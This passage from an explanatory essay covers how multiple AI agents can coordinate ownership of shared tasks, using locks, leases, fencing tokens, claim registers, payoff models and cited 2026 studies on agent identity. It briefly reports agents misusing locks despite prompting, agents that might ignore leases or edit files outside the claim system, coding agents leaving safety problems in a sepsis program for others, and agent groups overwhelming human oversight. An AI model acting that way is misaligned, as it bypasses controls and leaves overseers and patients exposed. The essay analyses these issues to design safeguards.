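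Some servers cannot check tokens. For these, Chubby can keep a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder fails. A 15-second delay would keep B out until second 45, by which time A's write would have arrived. If A had stalled for 50 seconds instead, the delay would not have helped.

#### Two leaders

Machines can also disagree about which of them leads a group. Chubby usually runs on five machines, which elect a leader by majority vote. Any two majorities of five share at least one member, and the voters promise not to elect another leader for a few seconds. A new leader also picks a new number and rejects requests that carry an older number. Burrows reports that elections typically took a few seconds but sometimes took as long as 30 seconds.

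A majority is not enough if the promises depend on unreliable clocks. Kleppmann gives an example from Redlock, a locking method that also uses five machines. One client gets the lock from machines 1, 2 and 3. The clock on machine 3 then jumps forward, so its lease expires early, and a second client gets the lock from machines 3, 4 and 5. Both clients now have a majority. Redlock's creator published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by the conclusion that Redlock is unsafe when an error would corrupt data.

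### Reducing mistakes about ownership

Fencing tokens make a role error harmless in this example. Other remedies are meant to lower the error rate θ. With V = 4 and C = 10, cutting θ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the mean payoff in a Bourgeois population from 1.0 to 1.75.

A shared register of claims is one way to stop two agents from both acting as owner. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a workspace where coding agents claim files before they edit them. The software records the first claim and rejects any later one, and every agent can look up who holds what. This gives files a visible mark of possession, which a territory lacks while its owner is away.

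In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) measured the effect of such records with 32 simulated agents that chose tasks from a shared pool. The agents were simple programs rather than language models.

| | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.3 |
| Leases only | 64% | 3.8 |
| Leases and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.0 |

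Leases alone did little to stop repeated work, because an agent could take a lease on a task that another had already finished. The simulated agents always obeyed the leases, but Sarkar notes that the system could not force an uncooperative agent to obey them. No one has measured how often real AI agents would ignore a lease.

An agent that has been away also needs to know that its claim may have lapsed. A program that uses Chubby keeps its own cautious estimate of when its lease ends. If that time passes without a renewal, Chubby's software can warn the program to pause until it finds out whether it still holds the lock. The software that runs AI agents could similarly tell an agent which of its claims are still valid each time it resumes work. Otherwise, the agent might rely on an old message that assigned it the task.

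#### Abandoned locks and outdated registers

In Cursor's coding project, some agents failed while holding locks, and Lin reports that more prompting did not stop agents from misusing them. Leases would free abandoned locks when they expire, but their length is hard to choose. A slow agent can lose a task it is still working on if the lease is too short, while a lease that is too long keeps other agents waiting after the holder crashes.

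Gray and Cheriton found that 10-second leases gave most of the benefit in their system, but an AI agent may spend hours on a task. Its software could keep renewing the lease while the agent runs. Renewals would show that the agent had not crashed, but the agent might have moved on to something else and forgotten the claim.

A register can also be wrong about what an agent needs. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) presents a system in which coding agents declare, before they start, which parts of a program they intend to change. The system checks the declarations against each other and makes agents with incompatible plans work one after the other. It also uses leases and fencing tokens, so an agent that has lost its claim cannot write even if it is still running. These protections fail if an agent can change files without going through the system.

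Nikolaev's follow-up study (2026) tested two versions on 30 pairs of programming tasks, with three runs per pair. Half the pairs came from a group the benchmark labelled as conflicting. A run succeeded if both new features worked after the system combined them.

| | Success, all pairs | Success, conflicting pairs | Success, other pairs | Runs in which agents worked one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
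| No claims | 23% | 7% | 40% | 0% |
| All claims fixed at the start | 50% | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| Some claims added during the work | 22% | 33% | 11% | 40% |
| Always one after the other | 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% |

Fixed claims greatly reduced conflicts, but mainly because they almost always stopped the agents from working at the same time. They did no better than a rule that always made the agents take turns. The estimated time per run rose from 134 to 188 seconds.

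The more flexible version let more agents work in parallel, but it stopped 46 of 90 runs when an agent tried to make a change it had not declared. In 45 of those runs, the agent had declared the right file but not the right part of it. The claims came from a plan written before the coding began, and the system had no good way to update them when the work differed from the plan.

The study measured whether the agents' changes worked together but did not test whether agents fought over who owned a file. Its 30 pairs came from only seven larger tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

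### Making disputes less costly

A limit on retries caps how long an agent can keep competing for a task. In the war of attrition with V = 10, suppose software stopped both sides once each had lost 3, and their behaviour was otherwise unchanged. The average loss per side when both claim ownership would fall from 5 to about 2.3, but 55 per cent of these disputes would reach the limit before either side gave way. The system would still need a rule for who gets the task, or nobody might finish it.

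Programmers often avoid repeated collisions with random back-off, in which each program waits for a random time before it tries again. If two agents each pick a random whole number of seconds from 1 to 10, they pick the same wait one time in ten. Otherwise, the first to return can claim the task, but this helps only if the second accepts that claim.

A system can also check each agent's changes before sharing them. In *Aegis OS* (2026), each coding agent edits its own copy of the files. When an agent finishes, the software compares its copy with both the original and the current shared version. If two agents have made incompatible changes to the same lines, the software rejects the later submission before it alters any shared file.

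The software can also run a test on the private copy first. This could catch a less obvious conflict, such as one agent renaming a function while another adds code that uses the old name. A failed submission wastes computing time, but the earlier agent's work remains intact. This protection doesn't cover emails, payments or other actions outside the shared files, which an agent may be unable to reverse.

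Making fights less damaging can also lower payoffs, because the Bourgeois convention breaks down once C falls below V. With V = 4 and θ = 0.2, reducing C from 10 to 5 raises the mean payoff from 1.0 to 1.5, but reducing it to 3 turns every encounter into a fight and lowers the mean payoff to 0.5.

This calculation assumes that a challenger wins half its fights. If the software always rejects the intruder's changes, a challenge cannot succeed, so agents have no reason to try, even if a failed attempt would do them little harm. Making actions reversible is therefore safer when the system also protects the owner's claim.

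### Letting someone else decide

A tie-breaking rule can replace the contest. In Anthropic's compiler project, the first agent to claim a task got it, whereas a fencing-token rule favors the newest grant. Either rule can work if the same software receives every claim and enforces the result. The two rules would conflict if different parts of a system applied them to the same resource.

A coordinator can decide things a simple rule cannot, such as which task is more urgent, but consulting one takes time. At θ = 0.1 and C = 10, role errors reduce the mean payoff in a Bourgeois population by 0.5, so a coordinator that prevented every fight would be worthwhile only if consulting it reduced each agent's payoff by less than 0.5 per encounter. If agents consulted it only after discovering a double claim, and before either had done any damage, that limit would rise to 5 per dispute.

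Cursor tried having one agent check and combine the work of hundreds of others. Lin calls this agent an obvious bottleneck, and the company removed it. In the final design, a planning agent owned the whole project and could give full responsibility for parts of it to other planners, which could divide their parts again. This spreads the decisions among many agents, but two planners may still disagree about work that affects both their areas.

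People can become bottlenecks too. If agents raised 20 disputes an hour, one person would have three minutes for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that groups of agents can overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene.

#### Naming one responsible agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving one agent responsibility for safety would make a team behave more like a single agent. In one task, a manager and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Programs built by ordinary teams usually missed more cases than programs built by one agent.

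In some teams, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and gave it authority to change any file. Across the five Claude models tested, this raised the share of detected sepsis cases by an estimated 26 percentage points, about as much as using a single agent did. The benefit was uneven for two of the models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.

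Agents in these teams often left safety problems for someone else to fix, which is the opposite of two agents both claiming ownership. The results support naming one agent as owner when nobody takes responsibility, but they do not show that this would stop a determined rival. The other agents would also need to know who the owner is, or they might treat the owner's changes to their files as interference.

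### Agents from different organisations

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings according to who can make and enforce rules. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on common rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The remedies are easiest to apply in the first setting, where one organisation can impose them, and hardest in the third.

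Fencing tokens can fail when two companies keep separate registers for the same job. If one has issued 900 grants and the other 34, an expired claim numbered 900 from the first company would beat a current claim numbered 34 from the second. The numbers are useful only if the companies share a register or the resource issues the numbers itself.

The resource must also be able to tell the agents apart. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite survey figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat AI agents as having separate identities. Another 45.6 per cent run them on shared access keys. If two agents use the same key, a server that relies on that key to identify them cannot tell which agent made a request.

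Otsuka and colleagues reviewed existing standards and found that none covered every stage of an agent's identity. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, can tell agents apart but doesn't determine what they may do. OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account, works well when the person authorises one agent directly. It doesn't adequately cover cases where that agent passes authority to a second agent, which passes it to a third.

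*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that such a chain may cross several organisations, none of which can check all of it. The paper lists unresolved questions, including who may vouch for an agent and whose evidence should count if the chain causes harm.

*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each agent's authority against its organisation's current records just before it acts. The system would also reserve part of any shared limit and issue a permission that works only once. If two agents each tried to spend $60 from a $100 budget, both believing the money was available, the first reservation would leave only $40, so the second agent could not go ahead.

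*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) proposes linking separate registers so that agents can verify each other without one worldwide authority. Each group of organisations would govern its own register and connect to other groups through further agreements. This could help an agent discover who else has a claim, but only if the other organisation takes part.

Official work on standards is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), and asked for comments on how to identify agents, control their access and record their actions (NIST, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would adapt existing standards and trace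 each action to both the agent and the person who authorised it. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

Two agents that can both prove their identity and authority still need a rule for deciding whose claim wins. For example, two assistants might each prove that a different patient had authorised them to book a clinic's last appointment. If one assistant gave priority to the first request and the other to the most urgent patient, both could claim the appointment. The clinic would have to choose one rule and make its booking system enforce it.
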